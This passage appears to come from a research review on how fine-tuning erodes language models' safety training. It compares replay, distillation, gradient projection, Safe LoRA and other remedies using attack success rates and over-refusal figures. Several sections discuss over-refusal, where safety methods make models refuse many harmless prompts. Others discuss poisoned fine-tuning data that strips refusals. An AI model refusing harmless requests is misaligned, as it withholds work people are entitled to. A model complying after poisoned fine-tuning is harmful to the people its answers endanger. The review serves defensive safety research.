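These results matter to a company that sells fine-tuning, but like other experiments with harmful data, they are a poor test of forgetting. A-GEM did much worse than it did with benign data. Alssum and colleagues attribute this to the harmful examples directly contradicting the safety data, a conflict that gradient projection is known to handle badly.

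LwF seems to offer the best balance, but its results need checking. Its ASR is the same to one decimal place in the benign and poisoned tables for all three tasks, so one table's figures may have been copied into the other by mistake. When harmful examples made up 20% of the maths data, LwF's ASR rose to 55.6%, while DER's was 3.5% and reached only 4.8% at a 30% harmful share.

DER also needed few stored examples. Cutting them from 250 to 50 raised its ASR on maths from 2.3% to 3.5%. Alssum and colleagues compared the methods on Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B only with the maths task. DER lowered ASR from 83.7% to 7.1% on Mistral and from 78.8% to 4.0% on Gemma, with maths scores within about 2 points of ordinary fine-tuning. LwF lowered Mistral's maths score by 13 points.

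Over-refusal was the main drawback of DER and Lisa. Alssum and colleagues suggest that the additional safety data made the models more sensitive to anything that looks harmful. But distillation would also preserve any over-refusal the safety-trained model already had, and the table has no starting figure for that either.

### Keeping old behaviour or teaching new behaviour

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did report how their models behaved before fine-tuning, and both models had obvious faults that replay could preserve. Mistral-7B answered about half of the harmful requests, while Llama-3-8B refused most of the harmless but risky-sounding prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset. For each of three tasks, they added the same 500 safety examples to the 5,000 task examples and varied only the replay terms in the loss. The table shows averages over three task orders.

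| Model and training | ASR | Over-refusal, OR-Bench hard | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 13.0% | 4.8% |
| Mistral, ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Mistral, supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 28.0% |
| Mistral, logit distillation (DER) | 46.7% | 18.1% | 7.9% |
| Mistral, both (DER++) | 7.1% | 60.5% | 17.3% |
| Llama, original | 5.8% | 72.4% | 4.8% |
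| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 38.3% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Llama, supervised replay | 1.2% | 77.2% | 24.9% |
| Llama, logit distillation (DER) | 4.9% | 74.9% | 4.5% |
| Llama, both (DER++) | 1.4% | 72.3% | 10.5% |

Distillation kept both models close to where they started. Llama therefore had a low attack success rate (ASR), but it also still refused about three-quarters of the hard harmless prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning had largely removed these refusals.

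Supervised replay made Mistral safer than the original model, so it can't have worked by retention alone. The stored harmful requests were all ones the original model already refused, yet after training on them Mistral refused nearly all the test requests, including many it used to answer. Only distillation retained the old behaviour in the continual-learning sense.

The two studies seem to disagree about which kind of replay is safer. In the poisoned runs, DER had a lower ASR than SafeInstr, which uses supervised examples, but on Mistral it had a far higher ASR than supervised replay. The choice of model to copy helps explain the difference, because distillation can only be about as safe as that model. Alssum and colleagues copied a model that had just been trained on 5,000 refusals and was probably much safer than the original Mistral.

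DER++ caused less over-refusal than supervised replay but improved safety less on Mistral. Its ASR stayed low across all six task orders, averaging 7.4% on Mistral and 1.1% on Llama, and every run ended below the starting level. In the single order tested on Gemma-2-9B, supervised replay again caused more over-refusal, raising it on the hard prompts from 79.0% to 91.6%, while distillation raised it only to 82.4%.

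None of this showed up in the task scores. Mistral's final code-completion score was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method, including ordinary fine-tuning. A customer who checked only the new task would not notice that the model had begun refusing most of the hard harmless prompts.

Balancing the stored examples reduced over-refusal somewhat. With 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts instead of 350 and 150, Mistral's over-refusal under DER++ fell from 58.8% to 48.0% in one task order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in another. ASR rose from 8.3% to 13.8% and from 6.7% to 7.9%, respectively. Over-refusal was still far above the original 13.0%, so the shortage of harmless examples explains only part of the increase.

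### Getting hold of the safety data

Strict replay requires the original safety data, which developers rarely publish even when they release a model's weights. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had models generate a substitute. For each of 38 areas, such as theft or privacy, they prompted the model to repeat a request it had supposedly refused, then collected its answers to the requests it produced. A safety classifier flagged the unsafe answers, and the model rewrote them as refusals. The resulting examples made up 10% of the fine-tuning data.

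| Model | ASR at start | After ordinary fine-tuning | With generated safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | 0.60% | 0.95% | 0.50% |
| Llama-3 8B | 3.73% | 6.28% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.39% | 16.41% | 10.70% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.25% | 45.54% | 13.68% |

(The figures after fine-tuning are averages over five maths, medical and language tasks.)

All four models ended up safer than they began, so the method again did more than preserve their original safety. On Llama, most of the benefit came from rewriting unsafe answers as refusals, which taught the model to refuse requests it used to answer. When Fang and colleagues replayed Llama's answers without filtering or rewriting, ASR was 5.91%, barely better than with no replay. Dropping the unsafe answers gave 4.99%, and rewriting them as refusals gave 0.58%.

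The weak result for unedited answers is hard to explain under the forgetting view, because replaying a model's own answers should work like a rough form of distillation and bring ASR back to about 3.73%. It may have fallen short because a single sampled answer contains much less information than a full set of scores. Fang and colleagues also sampled equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases when they could. If they did so here, about half of the replayed answers would have been harmful.

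OLMo2 was the only one of the four models with public safety data, so it was the only one on which strict replay could be tested. With replay, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.60%, the same as before fine-tuning. This is consistent with replay preserving safety training, but ordinary fine-tuning had raised ASR by only 0.35 points, so there was little loss to prevent.

Other public safety data can be a poor substitute. Mixing in BeaverTails, the source of Alssum and colleagues' harmful examples, raised Llama's ASR to 31.60%, even though Fang and colleagues had removed every answer labelled unsafe. Another dataset, AEGIS, helped three of the models but made OLMo2 worse. More replay isn't always better. In the maths runs, Llama's ASR on one set of harmful prompts rose from 0.86% to 8.07% when the generated data's share rose from 10% to 30%. Fang and colleagues suspect that the extra data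 added noise. They did not measure over-refusal, so the gains may have come with more refusals of harmless requests.

Replay also requires whoever runs the training to include safety examples. A company that fine-tunes models for customers can add them to every job, as Alssum and colleagues assume, but someone who downloads an open model can leave them out. Distillation also requires the old model's scores for the stored examples. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 200-token refusal has 6.4 million scores, which is manageable for a few hundred examples.

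### Why a working remedy does not settle the cause

Training on refusals also makes models safer when they have no safety training to forget. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned base versions of LLaMA and Falcon, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, on 20,000 Alpaca examples mixed with 100 to 2,000 safety examples, mostly refusals. Without the safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions in a manual check. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples made the models substantially less harmful with no clear loss of general ability. With 2,000, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA was overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts from XSTest.

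This method is almost the same as supervised replay, with the same benefit and side effect. The success of supervised replay on a chat model therefore cannot show that the model was forgetting.

Distillation is better evidence because it can't teach refusal to a model that never refused. Its success shows that a model can keep its refusals if training preserves its output scores on a few hundred stored examples. Bach and colleagues object that continual-learning researchers designed replay to retain tasks, not alignment. DER's results suggest that the method also works for alignment, but not necessarily that models lose safety training for the same reason they forget tasks. If safety training is shallow, distillation works because it preserves the scores for the first few tokens. If the weak point is a route near the output, preserving the output scores would protect that too.

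Researchers could learn more by applying distillation to only part of each stored refusal, matching the old scores on the first five tokens in one run and on all the later tokens in another. The distillation term would have the same total weight in both runs. If safety training is shallow, nearly all the protection should come from the first five tokens. If matching the later tokens also kept the model refusing from the start of its replies, the weights behind refusal would have to be shared more widely, as the forgetting view assumes.

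## Limits on how far fine-tuning may move the model

Replay adds safety examples to the training data. Other remedies limit how far the weights may move during fine-tuning, or in which directions. If fine-tuning damages refusals by accident, such a limit should protect them without teaching the model anything new about safety.

### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

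L = L_task + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old training, Fᵢ is that weight's entry on the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Moving a weight with an Fᵢ of 100 adds a hundred times as much penalty as moving one with an Fᵢ of 1 by the same amount. The method needs the old data only once, to compute the Fᵢ.

Like the formula for forgetting, the penalty assumes that the old training ended at a minimum and that the weights stay close to it. It also assumes that each weight affects the old loss independently. Suppose the safety loss depends only on the sum of two weights, as ½ × 100 × (a + b)². Starting from the minimum, raising a by 0.1 and lowering b by 0.1 leaves the loss unchanged, while raising both by 0.1 increases it by ½ × 100 × 0.2² = 2. With λ = 1, the penalty is 1 in both cases, so it discourages the harmless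 change and underestimates the damage from the harmful one. If 1,000 weights acted together this way, the penalty for raising them all equally would underestimate the damage by a factor of 1,000. This matters for refusal if refusal depends on a few directions that each involve many weights, as the Fisher measurements suggest.

The penalty also gets weaker as the model becomes more confident in its refusals, because the Fisher matrix shrinks. Its largest eigenvalues fell roughly a hundredfold when Guo and colleagues added safety training. With λ unchanged, elastic weight consolidation would protect the most thoroughly trained refusals least. Either problem could help explain why elastic weight consolidation left the attack success rate (ASR) at 44.8% after maths training in Alssum and colleagues' comparison.

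### Removing the part of an update that conflicts

Gradient projection restricts the direction of an update. Gradient episodic memory (GEM), the method that A-GEM simplifies, stores examples of old tasks and changes any update that would raise the loss on them. Orthogonal gradient descent is stricter. It removes every component along the stored gradients from old tasks, even one that would have improved performance on those tasks.

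Suppose the task gradient is (−2, 1) and the safety gradient is (1, 0). Training moves against the gradient, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights by (0.2, −0.1) and raises the safety loss by about 0.2. The dot product of the two gradients is −2, so they conflict, and projection gives

(−2, 1) − (−2)(1, 0) = (0, 1)

and the step becomes (0, −0.1), which leaves the safety loss unchanged to first order. If the task gradient were (2, 1), GEM would leave it alone because the step would lower the safety loss. Orthogonal gradient descent would still reduce it to (0, 1).

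*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the more lenient rule to safety. At every step, it computes a gradient that would bring the model's predictions on a batch of safety examples closer to the original model's. If the task gradient conflicts with this safety gradient, the method removes the conflicting component from the task gradient. It then adds the safety gradient to the update, so it also includes a form of distillation.

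The main tests of SafeGrad used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model from Google, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. Most were film reviews, and between 5% and 25% were harmful requests with compliant answers. As the harmful share grew, the attack success rate rose from 34.9% to 53.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and from 3.1% to 37.5% with SafeInstr, which adds safety examples to the data. With SafeGrad, it stayed between 3.3% and 4.4%. Accuracy on the reviews averaged 93.7% with SafeGrad and 94.3% with ordinary fine-tuning.

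It is less clear how much of this protection comes from the projection. On benign data, Yi and colleagues report a cosine of 0.02 between the task and safety gradients, so the projection should seldom be needed and SafeGrad becomes close to plain distillation. When all the data were harmful, the cosine fell to −0.16, but even then projection removes only 0.16², or 2.6%, of the task gradient's squared length. This helps explain why the method reduces accuracy so little, but it also leaves the harmful examples with nearly all their influence, in directions orthogonal to the safety gradient.

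Alssum and colleagues' film-review runs with 10% harmful data also point to distillation, though they used a different model and different test prompts. A-GEM, which projects but adds no safety gradient, left ASR at 15.0%. DER, which distils but does not project, left it at 5.9%, much closer to SafeGrad's 3.9% with the same share of harmful data.

### Safe LoRA

Safe LoRA needs no safety examples. It uses the difference between a chat model's weights and its base model's as a guide to what post-training added. For each weight matrix,

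V = W_chat − W_base

P = V Vᵀ / ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. After fine-tuning, Safe LoRA compares each change ΔW with its projected version PΔW. If their cosine similarity is no higher than a threshold τ, the projected version replaces the original.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied Safe LoRA to the models they had fine-tuned on three benign tasks in a row. With τ = 0.5, Llama-3-8B's average ASR fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, while over-refusal on the hard OR-Bench prompts rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. The original Llama had an ASR of 5.8% and an over-refusal rate of 72.4%, so both figures moved slightly more than halfway back to their original values. They describe this as a trade-off between safety and over-refusal, but Safe LoRA may have just undone about half of what fine-tuning did to the model's tendency to refuse. It may also have undone much of what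 the model learned from the tasks, since they did not measure task scores after the projection.

The formula makes this plausible, because P also rescales updates that already lie in the permitted directions, whereas a true projection would leave them unchanged. For example, if V scales its inputs by 0.1 in each of 100 directions and maps all others to zero, then ‖V‖ is 1, and P shrinks an update that lies entirely in the permitted directions to 1% of its size.

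With the same threshold, average ASR on Mistral-7B was 72.4%, slightly higher than the 69.6% without Safe LoRA. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then varied the threshold for one task order. ASR was between 72.9% and 77.5% for thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, but 50.4% for a threshold of 1.0, which replaces every update. The original Mistral's ASR was 52.1%, so the lower ASR at 1.0 could also be the result of erasing most of the fine-tuning.

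Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's test put Safe LoRA at a disadvantage because they applied the projections only after training the model on all three tasks, so it learned the second and third tasks from a starting point that Safe LoRA had not corrected. They also did not tune the threshold for each model.

### Protecting other abilities from safety training

The stability-plasticity dilemma also applies to safety training itself, which can damage a model's existing abilities, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, treat general ability as the old task and safety as the new one. They compute one gradient on a small set of helpful answers and another on a small set of truthful ones. They then remove from each safety update the component that lies in the plane spanned by these two gradients, whether it would help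 or hurt general ability.

They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct further safety training on 10,000 examples, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO. They compared projection with ordinary training and with mixing 10,000 general examples into the data, which is replay in reverse. In the table, higher scores are better. StrongREJECT and WildChat measure safety, IFEval measures instruction following, MMLU measures general knowledge, and SimpleQA measures the accuracy of short factual answers.

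| Model and training | StrongREJECT | WildChat | IFEval | MMLU | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 56.6 | 15.8 | 67.3 | 71.1 | 1.9 |
| Llama, safety training | 99.9 | 59.4 | 43.3 | 69.0 | 0.3 |
| Llama, with projection | 94.5 | 45.8 | 57.7 | 70.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama, with general data | 75.7 | 17.6 | 59.2 | 66.7 | 4.1 |
| Qwen, original | 44.8 | 16.0 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen, safety training | 95.5 | 65.8 | 51.9 | 72.1 | 0.5 |
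| Qwen, with projection | 97.1 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 70.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen, with general data | 73.2 | 35.2 | 56.9 | 70.9 | 3.5 |

Projection prevented about 60% of Llama's loss in instruction following and nearly all of Qwen's. It made Llama's safety training less effective, especially on WildChat, and left Qwen with a slightly lower MMLU score than ordinary safety training did. Mixing in general data protected Llama's instruction following about as well as projection did but lost much more of the safety gain on both models. In a comparison of supervised training times, ordinary training took 1 hour 49 minutes, projection 2 hours 56 minutes and mixed data 4 hours 5 minutes.

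Sun and colleagues also report that the average gain over ten tests was higher with projection than with ordinary safety training, rising from 19.74% to 32.98% on Llama and from 33.98% to 42.74% on Qwen. These figures are misleading because they average relative changes, and the original Llama answered only 1.9% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. Projection's 3-point improvement on that test therefore counts as 158%, which adds 15.8 points to Llama's average, more than the 13.24-point improvement reported across all ten tests. Without SimpleQA, Llama's average would be 31.4% with ordinary safety training and 28.6% with projection, while Qwen's would be 47.1% and 48.5%. Sun and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual scores.

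Refusal is not the only behaviour learned late that further training can badly damage, which is relevant to whether it is unusually fragile. After ordinary safety training, Llama scored 24 points lower on instruction following, which models learn largely in post-training, but only 2 points lower on MMLU, which tests knowledge that comes mostly from pre-training. Some of the loss in instruction following may have another cause, however, because a model that has become too ready to refuse will also fail harmless instructions.

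One Qwen model seems to have lost some instruction-following ability in safety training and then lost most of its safety gains in further fine-tuning. After supervised safety training alone, Sun and colleagues' Qwen had exactly the same StrongREJECT and WildChat scores as the safety-trained Qwen that Guo and colleagues used, so the two are probably the same model. Safety training lowered its IFEval score from 64.3 to 57.3, and fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then removed nearly all its gain on StrongREJECT. Either ordinary interference or a specific conflict between refusing and answering would explain both losses.

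### Does a projection have to follow the model?

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues that projections give only temporary protection unless they are continuously updated, because curvature bends the training path and the sensitive directions shift.

This is a good objection to checking for conflict only at the start of training, but it is weaker against a fixed projection applied to every update. In the earlier example with two weights, training first moves u, which does not affect safety, and then drifts along s, which does. If a projection removes the s component from every update, s stays at 0 however the path would otherwise bend, and the quartic law does not apply. The projection fails only if the directions that affect safety rotate away from the ones it covers. The paper's analysis treats this rotation as a minor correction early in training, which implies that a fixed projection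 should work for a while if it covers the right directions.

Projecting against the safety gradient is more vulnerable, because that gradient is close to zero when safety training has converged, so at first there is little to project against. A-GEM and SafeGrad address this by recomputing the gradient during training. Suppose the model has drifted by 0.01 in a direction with a curvature of 100. The safety gradient in that direction is now 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the next projection can block further drift. By then, the safety loss has risen by only ½ × 100 × 0.01² = 0.005. In practice, each small batch of safety examples gives a noisy estimate of the gradient, so some drift will get through.

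Sun and colleagues tested how often their projection needed updating, though they were protecting general ability, not refusals. They trained Qwen with DPO and recomputed the reference gradients every 2, 5 or 10 steps, or never.

| Reference gradients | StrongREJECT | IFEval | MMLU | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 63.6 | 63.2 | 73.4 | 1.6 |
| Never recomputed | 65.1 | 60.8 | 74.9 | 1.5 |
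| Every 10 steps | 65.0 | 61.9 | 72.9 | 2.9 |
| Every 5 steps | 72.6 | 63.4 | 72.8 | 3.4 |
| Every 2 steps | 80.6 | 59.9 | 72.4 | 3.5 |

On SimpleQA, the fixed projection did not help, while frequent updates restored the original score of 3.3. The other two ability tests do not follow this pattern. MMLU was highest with the fixed projection, and IFEval was lowest with the most frequent updates. Each update also draws a new batch of reference examples, so part of the benefit may come from covering more directions rather than from following directions as they shift.

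### Low-rank and sharpness-aware training

LoRA and sharpness-aware training need no safety data or separate safety gradient. The change that LoRA adds to a weight matrix has the form

ΔW = (α/r) B A

where A and B are narrow matrices, r is the rank and α is a scaling factor. The rank limits how many independent directions the change can use within each matrix, but it does not limit the size of the change.

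On Alpaca, Guo and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA and with ASAM, a sharpness-aware method. At each step, ASAM finds nearby weights where the fine-tuning loss is higher, computes the gradient there and applies it to the actual weights. The table gives ASR after 100 and 5,000 examples.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (6.2% at start) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (7.3% at start) |
|---|---|---|
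| Full fine-tuning | 75.4%, 71.2% | 63.6%, 57.9% |
| ASAM | 63.3%, 68.5% | 32.7%, 60.3% |
| LoRA | 2.4%, 44.8% | 4.5%, 9.1% |

Guo and colleagues argue that when there is little data, both methods stop the loss from becoming sharply curved near the network's output, but that the damage accumulates as training continues. Their evidence is the attack success rate, since they report the change in curvature only for full fine-tuning.

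A simpler explanation for LoRA's result with 100 examples is that the model had barely changed. With a batch size of 32 and five epochs, it received about 20 updates. LoRA also starts slowly because its matrix B is normally zero at first, which makes the initial gradient for matrix A zero too. Guo and colleagues measured safety and general ability but not how much the models had learned from Alpaca, so we cannot compare the methods at equal amounts of learning.

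Other results show that a low-rank update can do a lot of damage. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on risky financial advice gave it a harmfulness rating of 4.71 out of 5 with LoRA and 3.82 with full fine-tuning. LoRA did less damage than full fine-tuning when the data was the 100 Alpaca examples most similar to harmful data, with ratings of 1.18 and 3.70. When Sun and colleagues used LoRA for both stages of Llama's safety training, its IFEval score fell to 16.8, compared with 43.3 when they trained without LoRA.

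ASAM's weak protection is less surprising, because ASAM steers training toward a flat region of the new task's loss, whereas the damage to refusals depends on the curvature of the safety loss. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' experiments with small networks, settings that favour wide minima helped more when applied to the first task than to the second. Using ASAM during safety training would therefore better test whether flatness protects refusals. Guo and colleagues' comparison was also uneven, because they used a smaller batch size for ASAM, which gave it twice as many updates as full fine-tuning.

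### Learning from the model's own answers

Training a model on its own answers, as on-policy reinforcement learning does, can also keep it close to its starting point. Supervised fine-tuning usually relies on answers from people or another model. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2025) and *Retaining by Doing* (Chen et al., 2025) report that on-policy reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. *RL's Razor* also reports that forgetting can be predicted from how far the model's answers on the new task diverge from the starting model's.

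Suppose a model answers a question with A 40% of the time, B 10% of the time and C 50% of the time, and that A and B are both correct. Reinforcement learning that rewards A and B equally could keep their proportions and end at 80% A and 20% B. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model would be ln 2, or 0.69. If the model is instead fine-tuned on supervised data that always give B, it must move to 100% B, a divergence of ln 10, or 2.30. Both models answer correctly every time, but the supervised one has moved more than three times as far. Even if reinforcement learning settled on A alone, the divergence would be 0.92.

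Fraser and colleagues' experiment suggests that something similar applies to refusals, since their Llama model lost much less safety when they trained it on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions. However, divergence on a customer's task does not show how the model responds to harmful requests. Two models could change equally in how they answer questions about recipes, while only one moves in the directions that refusal depends on. On-policy training is also no protection if the reward favours bad behaviour, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment with o3-mini.

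A direct test would train copies of one chat model on the same harmless task, some with supervised fine-tuning and others with reinforcement learning. At several levels of divergence from the original model, it would measure the refusal margin and the margin for an ordinary behaviour learned as late in training as refusal. If divergence predicted the decline in both margins equally well under both methods, safety erosion would look like ordinary forgetting. If supervised fine-tuning weakened refusal more than reinforcement learning did at the same divergence, but did not do the same to the ordinary behaviour, the answers in the supervised data would be causing some damage specific to refusal.

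## How keeping safety differs from keeping a task

Replay, distillation and limits on weight changes all treat refusal as one more old task for the model to keep. Safety differs from an ordinary task mostly in how much its loss matters, how researchers measure that loss and who wants to prevent it. Only a difference in how the behaviour is lost could show that safety erosion differs from forgetting. Two possible differences of this kind are that benign training data contain no harmful requests, and that a model that stops refusing such requests may answer them competently, whereas a model that forgets a task gets worse at it.

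### Differences in how the behaviour is lost

A fine-tuning dataset of recipes or maths problems contains no requests that a model should refuse, so whether the model keeps refusing them depends on how it generalises from the new examples. But missing old examples also cause ordinary catastrophic forgetting. In class-incremental learning, a network learns to recognise categories of image in batches, and each new batch leaves out the old categories. Because the correct label is always a new one, the network comes to favour new labels even for images from old categories. *Class-incremental learning* (2020), a survey, calls this task-recency bias. Benign fine-tuning is similar, because the correct response in nearly every example is to answer rather than refuse.

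Forgetting also depends on whether the network is given the task along with the input. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania et al., 2018) describes a network that learns handwritten digits in pairs, from 0 and 1 up to 8 and 9. In a "multi-head" test, the researchers specify which pair an image comes from, so the network only has to choose between two digits. In a "single-head" test, it has to choose among all ten, which is much harder. A chat model is always in the single-head situation, because nothing marks a prompt as belonging to its safety training or to the customer's task. Single-head experiments are therefore the better guide to how fast ordinary forgetting should reduce refusals.

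Refusing is also an exception to the habit of answering, and networks tend to forget rare categories sooner than common ones. *Imbalanced Continual Learning with Partitioning Reservoir Sampling* (2020) reports this in each of three successive tasks, with both elastic weight consolidation and replay. Liu, Liu and Cui (2024), in *Prior-free Balanced Replay*, found the same and observed that rare examples usually lie near the boundaries between tasks, where the network is less certain. If refusals make up a small share of a model's post-training data, ordinary forgetting could affect them more than most behaviours. The comparison is loose, though, because a small share of a large dataset can still be thousands of refusals.

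A model can forget something and still produce competent output. An image classifier that forgets a category gives images from that category one of its newer labels, which it may still use correctly elsewhere. Similarly, a model that stops refusing may write working malware. The competence of such harmful answers looks like a stronger objection to calling the loss ordinary forgetting when the comparison is a model that forgets French grammar and so writes bad French.

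Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, trained a classifier on 100 categories in five batches of 20, with a few stored images of the old categories. It ended up strongly biased towards the newest 20. They then froze the rest of the network and retrained only the last layer on all the images, which improved accuracy across the 100 categories by 20%. Much of what the network needed to recognise the old categories had survived. They could also undo part of the bias with only two numbers, α and β, by changing the score o of every new category to

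αo + β

Researchers could try something similar on a fine-tuned chat model by adding a constant to the scores of refusal openings. If this returned both the attack success rate (ASR) and over-refusal to roughly their original levels, fine-tuning would mostly have shifted the balance between refusing and answering. If ASR came down only when over-refusal rose well above its original level, the model would also have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

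A definition of forgetting strict enough to exclude a shift towards answering would also exclude much of what continual-learning researchers call forgetting, so it would not set safety apart. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) objects that the standard measure of forgetting in image classifiers fails to separate genuine forgetting from confusion between similar categories. The distinction between losing refusals and learning to comply raises much the same issue.

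How dangerous it is for a model to lose its safety training depends partly on what the model can still do. Suppose fine-tuning lowers two models' safety scores by 40 points each, and also lowers the first model's chemistry score by 40 points but leaves the second's intact. The second model has forgotten less but is probably more dangerous.

### What an average hides

Continual-learning researchers usually report forgetting as an average over tasks. Chaudhry and colleagues define it, after training on task k, as

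F_k = (1 / (k − 1)) × Σ (best earlier score on task j − current score on task j)

where the sum runs over the k − 1 earlier tasks. The best earlier score need not be the first one. If accuracy on a task goes from 70% to 80%, 60% and then 50%, they count 30 points of forgetting, not 20.

Suppose a model has learned five ordinary tasks and safety, and further training costs it 1 point on each task and 40 points on safety. Its average forgetting is

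(5 × 1 + 40) / 6 = 7.5

A model that lost 7.5 points on every task would have the same average forgetting score. If researchers left safety out of the average, as they often do, the score would be only 1 point. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured forgetting only on the benign tasks that came before the last one, and it averaged at most 2.3 points after ordinary fine-tuning. Including safety as a third earlier task, with Llama's loss of 27.7 points, would raise the average to as much as 11 points.

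An average score is a suitable measure for a task such as translation, where a few mistakes among many good answers may be tolerable. It is less suitable for safety, because a person who wants malware needs only one working answer. If a model complies with a given request in 1% of independent attempts, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attack success rate (ASR) is also an average over prompts, so a model can have a low ASR and still fail completely on one kind of request.

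This is a good reason to report the worst results separately, but it doesn't imply a different cause. Machine-learning researchers already use worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group of examples a model handles worst. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) explains that ordinary training minimises the average loss, so large groups influence the model more and it can do badly on small ones.

Ordinary forgetting can also be very uneven. In *Defying Imbalanced Forgetting in Class Incremental Learning*, Xu, Meng and colleagues (2024) found that even when a network had learned categories from the same old task about equally well, its accuracy on them differed widely after later training. They argue that earlier researchers missed this because they reported averages. Categories that resembled the new ones tended to lose more accuracy, with a correlation of about 0.6. In their example, a network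 that learns "female" is more likely to forget "male" than "dog".

Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026), in *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, found that networks forgot some old categories much more than others, even when each had an equal share of the replayed examples. In 12% of training steps, the network badly forgot one category while becoming slightly better at another than it was when it first learned it. Similarity to the new categories predicted forgetting less well in later steps. The difference between the gradient from a category's few stored images and the gradient from all its original images was a better predictor. Replayed refusals could have the same problem if a few hundred examples represent some kinds of harm much better than others.

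Models that lose many refusals often keep most of their other abilities. Image classifiers also lose some categories while keeping others, so this selective loss is not enough to show that losing refusals is different from ordinary forgetting.

Ung and colleagues found that accuracy on their toxicity-labelling task fell unevenly across 13 demographic groups, each with the same number of examples. After training on yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell by 38 points overall but by about 48 for the worst-affected group. Accuracy fell most on statements about Muslims after each of the three capability tasks. Ung and colleagues call the gap between a group's loss and the overall loss "biased forgetting".

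How far performance drops during training can also matter. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested a network after every update as it learned 20 image tasks with replay. Its average accuracy at the end was 32.9%, but when they averaged the lowest accuracy each old task had reached since the network learned it, the result was 0.5%. Accuracy collapsed when a new task began and then partly recovered, which tests between tasks would have missed. A temporary collapse may not matter for a chat model that the developer releases only after training, but it would matter for a model that keeps learning while people use it.

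Other researchers look for the worst inputs, called adversarial examples, which are altered to make a network fail. Adversarial training teaches the network to resist them. *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning* (2023) treats the loss of this resistance during later training as catastrophic forgetting. Preserving the resistance can weaken other abilities. *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (2023) found that adversarial training on both old and new data made networks forget how to classify ordinary images faster, though adversarial training on only the stored old images reduced forgetting.

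Khan and Zaidi (2022), in *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested seven continual-learning methods and found that attacks could cause mistakes on any category, old or new. A remedy that preserves the average score therefore may not protect against someone who searches for failures. The low attack success rates that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado achieved with replay may not hold against such a person either, because they tested fixed harmful requests, not prompts optimised to break each model.

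### Errors in both directions

On most tasks, a higher score is better. A single safety score has to combine attack success rate (ASR) with over-refusal, and it can depend heavily on which harmless prompts researchers choose to measure over-refusal.

We can score a model by giving equal weight to avoiding harmful answers and answering harmless requests. With the hard OR-Bench prompts as the harmless requests, Llama-3-8B scored 60.9 before Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's ordinary fine-tuning and 75.3 afterwards, an apparent gain of 14 points. With the easier XSTest prompts, its score fell from 94.7 to 79.1, a loss of 16 points. Both calculations use the same models and harmful requests. On the hard prompts, the model gained more from dropping unnecessary refusals than it lost by answering harmful requests.

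Image classifiers can also err in both directions. Most become biased towards new categories, but Liu and colleagues found that a classifier could instead favour old categories that had far more examples than others. Chaudhry and colleagues warn that strong protection for old tasks can stop a network from learning new ones, which they call intransigence. The cause of a change in refusals doesn't depend on whether the change is considered good or bad.

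### When retention is not the aim

Alssum and colleagues aim to keep the safety loss after fine-tuning close to its earlier value. This makes sense if the starting model is safe, but it would preserve a serious fault in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Mistral, which started with an attack success rate of 52.1%.

Continual-learning researchers know this problem too. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (Lee, Jung and Moon, 2023) found that when a network learns a misleading shortcut from one biased dataset, the bias can carry over to later tasks and accumulate. Later training can also improve performance on an old task. Chaudhry and colleagues' measure of forgetting becomes negative when a model ends up better at a task than it ever was before, as happened when supervised replay made Mistral safer than the original model.

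An unsafe start also makes it harder to say which model forgot more. Averaged over the six task orders, Llama's ASR rose by 27.7 points and Mistral's by 16.6. But Mistral initially avoided harmful answers to only 47.9% of the requests, compared with 94.2% for Llama. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) accounts for weak starting models by dividing the drop in accuracy by the starting accuracy. By that method, Mistral forgot more, losing 35% of its safe behaviour to Llama's 29%. Neither method is wrong, since the rise in ASR measures additional harmful answers and the division gives the share of the original safe behaviour that was lost.

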